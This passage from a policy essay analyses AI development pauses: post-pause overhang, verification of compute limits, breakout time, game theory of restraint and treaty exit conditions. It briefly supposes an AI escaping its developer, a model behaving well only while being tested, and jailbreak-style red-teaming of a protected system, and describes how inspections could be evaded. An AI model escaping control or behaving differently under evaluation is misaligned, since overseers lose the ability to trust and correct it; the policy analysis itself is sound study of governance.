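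Officials can count chips, train inspectors and negotiate limits while companies continue to train models. This is a good reply to the claim that only a pause can prepare the world for another pause, but such a rehearsal would not reveal everything. Companies might cooperate with inspectors until an order to stop costs them billions, and governments might set up a system for pausing and never agree to use it. Grace's argument is therefore stronger where people need to show that they will actually stop than where they mainly lack equipment or trained staff.

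### What happens when a pause ends

An early pause may also achieve little if AI leaps ahead once the pause ends. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes an overhang as how much more capable leading laboratories could quickly make their systems if they wanted to and were allowed to. A pause on large training runs would cause a leap only if it ended suddenly or companies evaded it, and if companies could then make up for lost time.

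AI Impacts, a research group, compares two simple models of what happens after a pause ends. In one, companies jump to where they would have been without the pause. In the other, they resume at the old rate and stay behind by the length of the pause. The table shows the difference for a one-year pause, assuming the largest training run normally grows fourfold every year. Sizes are multiples of the largest run when the pause begins.

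| Time | No pause | Catching up to trend | Resuming at the old rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause begins | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Just before it ends, a year later | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Just after it ends | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| One year after it ends | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| Two years after it ends | 64 | 64 | 16 |

Suppose AI becomes dangerous at a size of 16. If companies catch up after the pause to the size they would have reached without it, the pause does not postpone the danger. Researchers spend a year studying old models, and then everyone has to adapt to a fourfold jump at once. If companies instead resume at the old rate, the danger arrives a year later and researchers gain a full year.

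AI Impacts thinks the truth is somewhere between the two. Companies learn from each training run how to do a larger one, so they could not simply skip the intermediate sizes. New models also bring in revenue, investors and skilled staff, and AI tools speed up research. A pause would interrupt all of this, so companies would be less likely to catch up completely afterwards.

The effect of a pause also depends on what companies are allowed to do during it. If chip factories keep working and researchers keep improving algorithms, possibly with help from existing AI, companies could probably make up much of the lost progress. The draft treaty restricts research on better chips and algorithms partly for this reason. Its rules would bring the world closer to the second model only while people obeyed them.

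Governments can also avoid a sudden jump by lifting the limit gradually. In the example, if they let the largest training run grow eightfold each year after the pause, it would return to the original trend after two years, at a size of 64. Growth would still be faster than normal, but society would see the intermediate models. AI Impacts therefore advises anyone who proposes a ceiling on training to plan how to lift it.

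A reader of AI Impacts raised the related problem that, even with a cap on training, a dangerous AI could spread across chips kept for other purposes if it escaped or if somebody trained it illegally. The reader estimated that GPT-4 took about 10,000 GPUs to train but could run on about eight, so the chips from one training run could run around 1,250 copies of the finished model.

### Burning a lead

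How much of its lead a company loses by pausing alone depends on which of the same two models is correct. If a company four months ahead of its rivals pauses for three months and then resumes at its old rate, its lead shrinks to one month. If it can catch up to its previous trend, it soon regains its four-month lead. A front-runner that pauses alone would therefore benefit from rapid progress afterward, even though such progress makes the end of a general pause dangerous.

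Bostrom considers burning a lead, where the leading company uses its head start to pause for safety work, one of the more attractive kinds of pause. It needs no new regulator or inspectors, and it is unlikely to become permanent, because the lead is gone once a rival catches up. If the need for more safety work is very clear, the rival might also agree to stop. But he notes that nobody knows for certain which company is ahead.

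Even a lead of a few months could be valuable on Bostrom's figures. In the scenario where the risk starts at 50% and developers skip straight to AGI, the first three and a half months of study reduce it to about 35%, and another year reduces it to 26%. A company with a four-month lead could therefore get more than half of the benefit by itself, if it still had the lead when AGI arrived and safety research was as productive as he assumes.

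A company that pauses early may be unable to pause again later. Anthropic thought it had probably lost much of its lead by holding back Mythos, and it cannot use those months again to hold back a more dangerous model. The best reason to delay a pause is therefore stronger for a leading company than for the world, because a pause uses up the company's lead but may not use up political support.

A government cap on training can also erase the leader's advantage, because companies that are behind can keep scaling up their training runs until they reach the same limit. When the government lifts the cap, several companies may be equally close to the next dangerous system, and none could slow down without falling behind. This is a serious drawback for anyone who expects a careful leader to use its lead well, but a smaller one for those who would rather not depend on any company's restraint.

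### Slowing down in a critical window

One response to these problems is to slow AI most during a critical window, when systems are advanced enough to help safety researchers but not yet too dangerous to control. AI Impacts argues that time is more valuable near this point because researchers have better models to study and know more about what the dangerous ones will look like. Unlike Alexander's surgical pause, a slowdown lets development continue, so society can adapt to each new system and less of an overhang builds up.

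Suppose AI would pass through the window in six months at full speed. If developers slow to a third of that speed as the window opens, researchers have 18 months. If the slowdown begins three months late, half the window has already passed, and researchers have 12 months in total. If it begins three months early, they still have 18 months, but the window opens six months later than it would have.

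Starting a pause early delays AI for everyone, while researchers lose some of their most useful time if it starts late. Someone who accepts Bostrom's assumptions might worry about both mistakes, since people die during a delay. Someone who gives much weight to future generations should strongly prefer to start early. Since nobody can reliably tell when researchers' most useful time will begin, that preference could mean starting the slowdown years earlier, which would make it much like Grace's immediate pause.

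A slowdown would still need cooperation if the leading developers were close together. Bostrom suggests that if American and Chinese projects were equally advanced when dangerous systems were close to being built, both countries could suspend large training runs for a limited time, perhaps with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres were idle. This would require much less of them than a permanent treaty. But they would have to agree on when to start, and each would need to believe that the other could not carry out large training runs elsewhere.

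## What can be verified now and later

A country that stops training AI will want evidence that its rivals have stopped too. To provide it, inspectors would have to find the world's AI chips, check what they are computing, and make sure nobody is secretly doing research that would get around the limits.

Nuclear treaties suggest that rivals can check each other this closely. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), the strongest verification systems in wide use have had no known major failures and caught the few known serious attempts at cheating. Earlier, weaker systems missed some major violations. The record is encouraging, but it probably overstates how well verification works because undetected violations would not appear in it.

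Aaron Scher, who helped write the draft treaty, has also studied how to check whether countries comply with one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys methods ranging from security cameras to new kinds of chip. Scher and Thiergart assume that a government might spend billions of dollars on cheating, and they want checks that would make a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long.

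### Finding the chips

Scher and Thiergart would begin with a register in which each government declares its AI data centres and the chips inside them. Foreign inspectors would then visit and check the identity numbers of a random sample of chips. If 100 of 10,000 declared chips were missing, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one. Cameras and guarded exits would make it hard to remove chips between visits. All of this uses existing technology, but governments would have to let foreigners into some of their most sensitive buildings.

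Chips could also report their location. A chip would exchange signals with servers around the world, and the time each signal took would show roughly where the chip was. Each chip would prove its identity with a secret key, so anyone who extracted the key could make another computer impersonate the chip. In late 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought chips secure enough for this were at least two years away.

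New chips are easier to track than old ones because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips. The register's main weakness is undeclared chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) write in *How to Catch a GPU* that finding hidden sites is the task most likely to become impossible as dangerous AI needs less compute. They note that Epoch AI has identified which companies own 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced. They think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

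The table shows how the outward signs of a data centre fade as it gets smaller. The last column shows how soon a site of each size could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, based on the treaty's assumption about chip speed.

| H100 chips | Power | Visible cooling equipment | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large cooling plant | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on a building this small | 28 hours |
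| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | 12 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | 4 months |

In one test, a program that searched satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that this is a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. The analysis also assumes that nobody is hiding the data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten think that if someone were, inspectors could not rule out a secret site with 10,000 chips, or even 100,000, though a site that large would be difficult to conceal. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* therefore treats satellite images as one check among several.

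A hidden site with 1,000 chips could exceed the draft treaty's limit on training compute in under two weeks. But the limit is deliberately low, and a training run 1,000 times larger than the limit would take the same site more than 30 years. Small hidden sites are therefore a serious danger only if people can build dangerous AI with little more compute than the treaty allows.

### Checking what the chips compute

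Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to tell forbidden training from permitted uses, such as answering a customer's questions with an existing model. This is hard because both consist of the same basic arithmetic. The table lists the main methods and Scher and Thiergart's November 2024 estimates of how long each would take to develop.

| Method | What it catches | What it misses | Time to develop |
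|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors read the code | Forbidden training in the code they see | Code that the operator conceals | None |
| Switching chips off | All use of those chips | Chips elsewhere; it also stops useful work | None |
| Limits on data links | Training spread across many groups of chips | Training that needs little communication | Under a year |
| Comparing power use with an approved pattern | Work that changes the pattern | Training disguised to match it | Under two years |
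| Repeating samples of declared work | False records | Work hidden in unexplained computing time | One to five years |
| A secure processor beside each chip | Forbidden operations | Flaws or back doors in the processor | Two to five years |

Scher and Thiergart consider limits on data links especially promising. Inspectors would divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. A group could still run a model that answers questions, because text takes up little data. But the groups could not efficiently train a large model together, because training requires them to keep exchanging large numerical updates. Inspectors could enforce the limits with network equipment and cameras, without seeing any code. However, the limits might block permitted work with images and video, and better methods of training across scattered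 sites could make the limits ineffective.

To check a developer's records, inspectors could repeat small parts of the recorded work in a data centre that both sides trust, and compare the results. Even if the developer is honest, the compute used may not match the official figure, because chips often repeat calculations to save memory. A training run that officially needs 10²⁵ FLOP may use 1.5 × 10²⁵. A dishonest developer could claim to be repeating calculations and use the extra 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for something else. That amount is more than the draft treaty allows for an entire training run.

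Both sides would also have to trust the equipment that does the checking. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record all the data entering and leaving a group of chips, even if there is no processor that both sides trust. Inspectors would still have to work out whether the recording showed a violation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) combines checks on the chips, the equipment around them and the staff, which makes sense when none of the methods is reliable alone.

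In 2025 *Verification for International AI Governance* judged that governments could verify compliance with rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. That effort has hardly begun. Chip-use checks still needed a lot of research and development in June 2026, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026). A pause that started now would therefore depend mostly on human monitoring, through on-site inspectors, cameras and access to the code.

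### Detecting forbidden research

Chip inspections cannot stop people from finding better algorithms. Scher cites research finding that developers used fewer than eight H100 chips to create about half of the new techniques in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The draft treaty lets anyone keep up to 16 H100s without declaring them. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and finding out which will work takes far more chips. Secret research could therefore continue on a small scale, but it would be harder to turn into a frontier model.

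Scher lists 28 ways to verify a ban on such research, and considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work the most useful against secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, already gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI treaty could add asylum for whistleblowers and their families.

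Whistleblowing works best against large projects. If each person on a secret project has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, a project of 500 people has about a 92% chance of being exposed that year, while a project of 20 has just under a 10% chance. The number of people needed may fall quickly, because AI companies are trying to automate research. Scher points out that most AI research now needs both experts and compute, but that a secret project will need only compute once AI can do the experts' work.

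Inspectors could also interview researchers, as the Chemical Weapons Convention already allows at chemical plants. An interview may reveal a lie or an inconsistency, but a well-prepared liar can pass. Lie detectors would add little, since scientists have not shown them to be reliable. The convention also lets inspectors demand entry to any site at short notice, but no country has ever used that right, so nobody knows how a powerful government would respond.

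Known AI companies would have to keep records of their meetings, code and experiments, and submit research plans for approval. AI systems could search these records for forbidden work and flag only possible violations for inspectors, which would protect trade secrets. Permanent inspectors could work on site, as they have at American nuclear power plants since 1978. Inspectors can find accidental violations and careless cheating in the records, but not anything that researchers do elsewhere or never write down.

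One of Scher's methods would make secret discoveries less useful even if nobody detected them. Inspectors would review all training on monitored chips for techniques they had not seen before, so a secret team would expose itself if it tested its ideas on the largest computers. The team could still use those ideas at a hidden data centre, which Scher considers the hardest problem for a research ban. Overall, he is uncertain how easily countries could verify such a ban.

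### How a fixed training limit erodes

Better algorithms steadily weaken any limit measured in FLOP. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly improvement. At that rate, a given number of FLOP will achieve after three years what would have taken 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times as many with the original algorithms. If the yearly factor is six, the multiple is 216.

Nobody knows the real rate well. Ho and colleagues estimated the threefold figure in 2024, but the estimates collected in *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. The table shows how three years of progress would affect the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

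| Yearly factor | What the same FLOP buys after three years | New limit needed to allow no more than today's | Time for 16 undeclared chips to reach the new limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No progress | The same | 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 years |
| 3 | 27 times as much | 3.7 × 10²² FLOP | 27 days |
| 6 | 216 times as much | 4.6 × 10²¹ FLOP | 3 days |
| 60 | 216,000 times as much | 4.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | 5 minutes |

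At a factor of six, the ban would have to cover training runs smaller than any the draft treaty monitors. Inspectors would also need to find much smaller groups of chips. The bottom row assumes the fastest estimate holds for three years, which is doubtful, but the limit would need frequent revision even at the slowest rate.

Research restrictions are meant to slow this progress. Scher guesses that making frontier AI research illegal would cut research effort to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, though he calls this guess speculative. If effort fell to 10% and progress slowed in proportion, a factor of three a year would become about 1.12, and the limit would allow only 39% more after three years. Progress might slow less than effort does, because the remaining researchers could concentrate on the best ideas or have AI do much of the work.

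### What governments could not reverse

Better algorithms are one of 15 developments that Barnett thinks could make it harder for governments to restrain AI later. He sorts them by how hard they would be to reverse and does not rank them by likelihood or importance.

| How hard to reverse | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Better algorithms; new kinds of AI that need much less training; training a catastrophically dangerous model; releasing one; releasing AI that can run without people |
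| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production; training across scattered sites; failed research restrictions; dependence on AI; geopolitical change |
| Reversible | Ways to fool chip monitoring; political influence of AI companies; refusal to allow foreign inspectors; unwillingness to enforce the rules |

Training a model is almost impossible to reverse, because even if a developer deleted every copy, a rival government would have no way to confirm that none was left. A model consists of its weights, the numbers that training produces, and the weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Developers also make many copies during normal training.

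A model that has not been deleted would also be much harder to control than a training run, because it needs so few chips to run that inspectors would have to monitor small groups of chips all over the world. Barnett therefore wants governments to stop before anyone trains a catastrophically dangerous model. His definition includes any model that could substantially help to build a more dangerous one.

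Barnett works at MIRI and helped write the draft treaty, and his table contains his own judgements. But it does show that waiting could create obstacles that are harder to remove than today's. Most governments would now refuse to let rivals inspect their data centres, but a serious accident could change their minds. Once an algorithm is widely known, no government can make it secret again. Some other obstacles would develop more gradually. Governments that expect a ban might stockpile chips, and a war between the United States and China would make negotiation almost impossible.

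He also argues that nobody will recognise a point of no return in advance, because researchers cannot say how many untracked chips are too many or predict a model's abilities before training it. He concludes that governments should act early to keep their options open. This is a good reason to start tracking chips, since little is lost if the danger turns out to be small. It is a weaker reason for an immediate halt, since the same uncertainty would have justified a halt in any earlier year.

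### Breakout time

Even the best inspectors will need time to notice a violation, and governments will need time to respond. Breakout time is the time between breaking an agreement and reaching the capability it forbids. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year away from a bomb, so that others could intervene if it began to build one. The deal later collapsed, mostly for political reasons that had little to do with this one-year margin.

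A proposal published in September 2026 would set limits on AI in the same way. Governments would estimate the breakout time, which is how long a skilled, well-funded team would need to get from the best permitted model to a dangerous one. A dangerous model is one that could improve itself without human help or help people carry out biological attacks. Governments would then tighten the limits until the estimate was at least two to three years. The proposal aims for a real breakout time of at least one year, and it leaves a wide margin because the estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

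Governments could adjust the limits on how powerful a model may be and how many chips anyone may hold. A more powerful model can help build its successor, which shortens the breakout time, so governments that permitted one would have to allow fewer chips. If someone leaked a better algorithm or released a powerful open model, governments would tighten the limits again.

Suppose a dangerous model would take 10²⁷ FLOP to train. A country with 10,000 hidden chips would need about three years. If algorithms improved threefold a year, a country that started a year later with the same number of chips would need about one year, and one that started two years later would need about four months. To bring that four months back up to three years, inspectors would have to be able to find any site with more than about 1,100 chips, and a site that small looks much like an ordinary building.

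A country could also break out openly by expelling the inspectors and using the chips it had declared. With a million chips, the same run would take 12 days. That is too short for sanctions to work, and perhaps for governments to agree on any other response. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that letting countries keep their chips may make the breakout time too short, but they hope strong verification and a willingness to enforce the treaty would make up for it.

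The September proposal also goes further than the draft treaty by having developers destroy the weights of at least GPT-6 and Claude's Mythos and Fable 5.1 models. Its writer thinks that at the current rate, AI is only one to two years from improving itself without human help, so a pause that left the newest models in use could start with too short a breakout time. If Barnett is right about deletion, rival governments could not confirm that the weights had been destroyed, and would have to assume a shorter breakout time than the official one.

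### What a later intervention would have to prove

An intervention with advanced AI would need different evidence. For example, a company might announce that a competitor is about to lose control of its AI, and say that it will use its own AI to shut down the competitor's project and then stop. Everyone else would want to know whether the danger is real, whether the company's AI will do only what it is told, and whether the company will keep its promise.

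To show that the danger is real, testers would first have to confirm that the model they tested is the one the competitor is using. They could do this by comparing digital fingerprints of the two. Scher and Thiergart consider this nearly solved in theory, though existing chips may not be secure enough against a determined government. The competitor would also have to cooperate, and it might refuse if a bad result would end its project.

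If dangerous models are rare, most of a test's alarms can be false even when the test is fairly accurate. Suppose 2% of frontier models are dangerous, and a test detects 90% of those but also flags 5% of the safe ones. Only about 27% of the models it flagged would be dangerous. A developer that pauses after a false alarm loses some weeks of work, but a company that destroys a competitor's data centres after one has attacked that competitor without justification. Intervening therefore requires much stronger evidence than pausing.

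Verifying that the company's own AI is aligned would be harder still, because a model may behave well only while it is being tested. Scher and Thiergart warn against relying on current tests to establish how a model is inclined to behave. They suggest countries could agree to train AI systems to refuse to break international agreements. They think this is probably feasible for current systems after a few years of work but may be as hard as alignment for more advanced ones.

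Outsiders would also have to trust the company to stop. They could ask it to keep every copy of its AI in a monitored data centre and let inspectors watch how the AI is used. But once the AI had disabled everyone else's projects, there might be nobody strong enough to stop the company from expelling the inspectors. The company would also have a reason to refuse inspections beforehand, because a competitor that learned of the plan could move its chips or attack first. A government that publishes its reasons and its conditions for stopping, as the draft treaty requires, is easier to hold to them, provided other members still have the power to object.

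Inspectors would check a pause mostly by counting chips, measuring electricity use and questioning people. These checks can fail, but inspectors know what to look for and can repeat a check if they doubt the result. A later intervention with advanced AI would depend on facts about a mind that nobody yet knows how to examine, and its operators might get only one attempt. This difference in verification is a strong argument for pausing early rather than planning to intervene later.

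The argument has limits, because deciding that advanced AI is safe enough to end a pause requires the same judgement about alignment. But governments can extend a pause if they are not satisfied, while a company that expects a competitor to destroy the world next month may feel it has to act anyway. Some later interventions also do not require an aligned AI. For example, a state could sabotage a data centre with ordinary weapons, though it would still need to prove that its target is dangerous and that it will stop.

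Waiting might also give people time to develop better tools for checking a pause. Secure processors and methods for repeating a developer's work could be ready in a few years, and governments might then accept inspections they would refuse now. Better tools would help only if chips stay easy to find and dangerous models still need a lot of compute. If 1,000 hidden chips were enough to build a dangerous model, better monitoring of 100,000 known chips would be little use.

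### How much power inspectors would need

Even a perfect verification system would give somebody a great deal of power. Scher's 28 methods include software that monitors researchers' computers, searches of their property and undercover operations to catch people willing to join a secret project. He warns that without proper safeguards, governments could use such methods to carry out political repression, suppress legitimate research or watch people who have nothing to do with AI. Carlsmith's *on restraining ai development for the sake of safety* raises the related concern that many forms of international restraint tend to concentrate power.

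Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve searches, and that a researcher's own government could oversee interviews. These protections would help against an overzealous foreign inspector, but they would do less for a researcher whose own government wanted to abuse the system, since that government would supervise the interview.

Better technology could make inspections less intrusive. Scher and Thiergart point out that giving inspectors more access can often make up for missing technology. For example, if no device can confirm what a chip is doing, an inspector can read the code. A pause that began today would therefore expose more company and government secrets than one that began after secure processors were ready.

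A later pause could require monitoring many more people. Today, inspectors could concentrate on companies with thousands of chips, but if algorithms kept improving, they might eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues call morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. A company or state that tried to stop all dangerous AI by itself would need to know as much as the inspectors about who had which chips, and would have to find out without asking permission.

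## In what order to build governance

Waiting could bring better inspection tools but also more computers to inspect, so governments have to decide what to build first. Proposals so far follow four main sequences.

| Sequence | Steps, in order | What the steps depend on | Where it is likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause first | Cap training; set up inspectors and safety standards during the pause; raise the cap in stages | Political will today; human inspectors; an agreed test for ending the pause | The pause collapses before the institutions are ready, or nobody can agree how to end it |
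| Build the means to pause | Register chips; pass laws that let someone order a halt; agree on a trigger; halt if it occurs | Money for machinery that may never be used; a trigger people recognise in time | Nobody gives the order, or AI becomes dangerous before the machinery works |
| Strengthen defences | Find weaknesses; repair them; stockpile equipment; accept that dangerous abilities will spread | Early warning; defenders with money and staff | An attack nobody prepared for, or an AI that escapes its developer |
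| Gain a lead, then slow down | Outpace rivals or deny them chips; stop near the danger; spend the lead on safety | A long lead; a leader willing to give it up | The leader has only a few months to spare, or keeps racing |

Governments that pause first have limited time to build the rest of the governance system. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's compute would match a paused leader in a little over two years, and a project with a hundredth would take about four and a half. Unless the pause slowed research a great deal, inspectors would have to learn to find hidden chips within a few years of its start.

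If it takes three years to register chips and train inspectors, and the first convincing warning comes one year before a dangerous model, a government that waits for the warning will be ready two years after the model arrives. Starting preparations now avoids that delay, but companies will keep improving their algorithms in the meantime, so inspectors will have to look for smaller sites by the time they are ready.

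Defences need the least agreement, since a hospital can repair its software without asking anyone. They also make a later pause less risky. A pandemic or a war might ruin the world while people wait for safe superintelligence, and Carlsmith points out that the case for slowing down gets stronger if people can reduce such dangers in the meantime. But repairing software does not solve the problem of controlling a superintelligence, so if losing control of one is the main danger, defences can only support one of the other sequences.

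Gaining a lead first may not provide enough time. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Carlsmith says that if everyone races to gain a lead they can use later, nobody may end up with much of one. In 2024 Amodei described a larger version of the plan, in which a coalition of democracies would use AI to gain military superiority, keep chips from its rivals, and share AI's benefits with countries that supported its strategy. That might produce a longer lead, but a rival that expected to lose might attack before the coalition had won.

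A government that cannot choose between these sequences could start with a register of chips, which is useful for pausing now, pausing later, or measuring a lead. Export controls are less versatile because they help the United States stay ahead but give China a reason not to declare its chips to a country trying to limit how many it has.

### Building the brakes

Carlsmith favours the second sequence, which he calls "building the brakes". He wants governments to be able to restrain AI development if stronger evidence shows that safety requires it. He addresses people who accept that, in some realistic scenarios, humanity dies unless it slows down. He argues that if they oppose any ability to slow down, their plan for those scenarios is to die.

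This is a good argument for having the option to pause, even if the danger is unlikely. Someone who sees a 5% chance that a pause will be needed can support a chip register for the same reason that people install sprinklers in buildings they do not expect to burn. Like Barnett's case for acting early, it is a weaker argument for an immediate halt.

Carlsmith thinks the usual objection, that rival governments will never agree to use the brakes, relies too much on today's politics, though he shares some of the pessimism. AI will affect more people's lives, evidence of the danger may accumulate, and AI may provide better tools for monitoring. He borrows an example from Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people in the Second World War and spent about $6 trillion in today's money, which shows that governments can make enormous efforts when they feel threatened. But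 the Allies could see their enemy, and they did much of their mobilising after the war had begun. With AI there may be no time to mobilise after the first disaster, which is a reason to build the brakes before most people feel threatened.

Carlsmith is most hopeful about brakes within a single country. He thinks it should be illegal for a company to take the next dangerous step in AI development until a neutral third party certifies that it meets clear safety standards, as regulators already do for aircraft and nuclear power. Governments are fairly good at deterring what they make illegal. But a country whose companies stop will worry about countries whose companies continue, and there is no world government to reassure it.

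He therefore expects international restraint to last for years, not decades. Because AI development needs so much compute, he thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident for at least a few years that nobody was building a model that could end the world. After that, better algorithms would make cheating too easy. He still thinks a few years would be very valuable, because safety researchers would solve the easiest problems first.

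### When each country would hold back

Whether a country uses its ability to pause depends on what it expects its rival to do. Carlsmith's two-country example gives a 50% risk of extinction if a country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. The choice between racing and going slowly also depends on how much each country would like the world that follows, which Carlsmith does not quantify.

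Suppose a country scores extinction as 0, a good future that it leads as 100, a shared future as 80, and one led by its rival as 60. If both countries rush, each is equally likely to finish first. The table shows the average score for each combination of choices.

| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 90% × 80 = 72 | 40% × 60 = 24 |
| Country rushes | 50% × 100 = 50 | Average of 50 and 24 = 37 |

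The country does better by holding back if the rival holds back, because 72 is more than 50, and by rushing if the rival rushes. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together. Each will join the hunt if the other does, but will otherwise chase a hare alone.

The result changes if the country cares much more about winning. If it scores a future led by its rival as 0 and a shared future as 50, mutual restraint is worth 45 and rushing alone is still worth 50. If the rival rushes, holding back is worth 0 and rushing is worth 25. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because the country now rushes whatever its rival does, although both would prefer mutual restraint, at 45, to a race, at 25. With Carlsmith's risks, a country will match its rival's restraint only if it values a shared future at more than 56% of one it leads.

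The two games call for different institutions. In the stag hunt, the country should hold back if it thinks there is more than about a 37% chance that its rival will do the same. Inspectors can raise that confidence without punishing anyone. In the prisoner's dilemma, even certainty that the rival will hold back is not enough, so the agreement also needs a penalty. In this example, a penalty of more than 5 points for rushing alone would make restraint the better choice.

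Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing consensus among AI developers that progress may soon have to slow, but that stopping alone would put a laboratory at too great a disadvantage. Stopping alone is a losing move in both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt, but in a stag hunt a laboratory would stop if the others did. According to Finke, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said at the 2026 World Economic Forum that they favoured a slower pace but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. These statements committed them to nothing, but if they meant what they said, their situation is closer to a stag hunt.

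Carlsmith also describes a case where holding back is best even if the rival rushes. Suppose both countries build superintelligence, and the two projects can fail independently. Humanity then survives only if both succeed, a 20% chance (50% × 40%). If the futures that follow score 80 on average, a race is worth 16, less than the 24 the country gets by leaving its rival to rush alone.

### How a false belief restarts the race

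Countries act on the risks they believe in, which may be wrong. Suppose the rival thinks the risk of extinction is 1% whatever anyone does. It then scores rushing alone at 99 and mutual restraint at about 79, so it rushes. An agreement would not tempt it either, because it also scores a race at about 79, and a race would bring AI's benefits sooner. The first country can predict this. Even if it knows the true risks, it now has to choose between 24 for restraint and 37 for rushing, so it rushes too. One country's mistake therefore deprives both of the outcome worth 72.

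The mistake can be much smaller than that. A country that accepts the 10% risk of going slowly will still rush past a restrained rival if it thinks that rushing alone carries less than a 28% risk.

A country can also be wrong about its rival's intentions. If each side would hold back but thinks there is only a 20% chance that the other will, both rush, and each takes the other's behaviour as proof that it was right. Carlsmith warns that assuming a rival will defect can be a self-fulfilling prophecy. Inspectors can correct this mistake, but not a mistake about how dangerous superintelligence would be, because counting chips doesn't measure that danger. Both governments would need evidence of it that they trust, perhaps from testing the same models. This is a reason to share test results even before anyone negotiates a limit.

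### What a pause must achieve before it ends

A country that joins a pause will also want to know how its commitment can end. Finke looked at eight international treaties, including agreements on nuclear weapons, biological weapons and the ozone layer, and found that none specifies what success would end the treaty. Most of their provisions on ending cover countries that want to leave early. A treaty on biological weapons may not need a success condition, because nobody expects those weapons to become safe. But most supporters of a pause want AI development to resume eventually, so they need to define what success would end the pause.

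Finke distinguishes conditions for relaxing an agreement, for example by raising the training limit, from conditions for ending it. Both kinds should be accurate, meaning that they are met only when the danger has fallen, even if companies with money at stake try to meet them by other means. They should also leave governments enough control over their own affairs, be easy to verify, and have worked in earlier treaties. Finke ranks these four criteria in that order. The table gives his ratings for accuracy and ease of verification, with the main weakness of each condition.

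| Condition | Accuracy | Ease of verification | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | The pause may continue after the danger has passed |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Developers can prepare to race as soon as it arrives |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | Members may dispute whether a withdrawal is legitimate |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Someone could stage an incident to prolong the pause |
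| A single global AI project | Medium | High | A country that has to take part can block the end |
| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Nobody has agreed how much is enough |

Progress in safety is closest to the purpose of a pause, but it is hard to turn into a test. Finke describes an experiment in which people tried to make a protected AI system produce harmful output. After 3,000 hours of work, no tester had succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result would have relaxed its limits too early.

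Carlsmith opposes requiring a formal proof of safety or near-universal agreement among experts before a pause ends, because humanity faces other dangers while the pause lasts. He puts the minimum reduction in AI risk that would justify waiting another year at between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. Once research is achieving less than that, the pause should end even if some risk remains. This rule is sensible in theory, but governments would be arguing over estimates because nobody can measure the risk from AI to within a percentage point.

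### Why a missing exit weakens the pause

Governments that expect large benefits from AI will be reluctant to sign an agreement that might withhold those benefits forever. Carlsmith thinks a plan with no way of approving further development is less likely to be adopted, although he acknowledges that "just shut it all down" has the advantage of being simple. Leaving out an approval process may help to unite a protest movement, because its members don't have to agree on what should happen in 20 years, but a finance ministry is less likely to accept it.

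An unclear exit also gives members a reason to cheat. Finke expects governments to change their minds about AI faster than about most subjects. If a government decides that the danger has passed and has no lawful way out, it may secretly break the agreement. The other members can predict this, so they will trust one another less. In the stag hunt, a country that loses trust in its rival goes back to rushing.

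Finke's own proposal is a five-year limit on training. During that time a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing it, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the members could not agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the limit by two years or let it end. Any member could withdraw because of extraordinary events by giving four months' notice.

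This lets members sign before they settle the hardest question, but it favors those who want the limit to end, because they can refuse both the conditions and the extension. The limit would also weaken as algorithms improved. If they improved threefold a year, the permitted compute would achieve 243 times as much by the end of the five years. Finke acknowledges that a limit on compute would not stop AI from improving.

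Finke's notice period for withdrawal is four months, a third of the length in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. He chose four months because that is the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre, and he wants members to be able to respond if an outsider starts catching up. But a withdrawing superpower would already have its data centres, and four months would give the other members very little time to change its mind.

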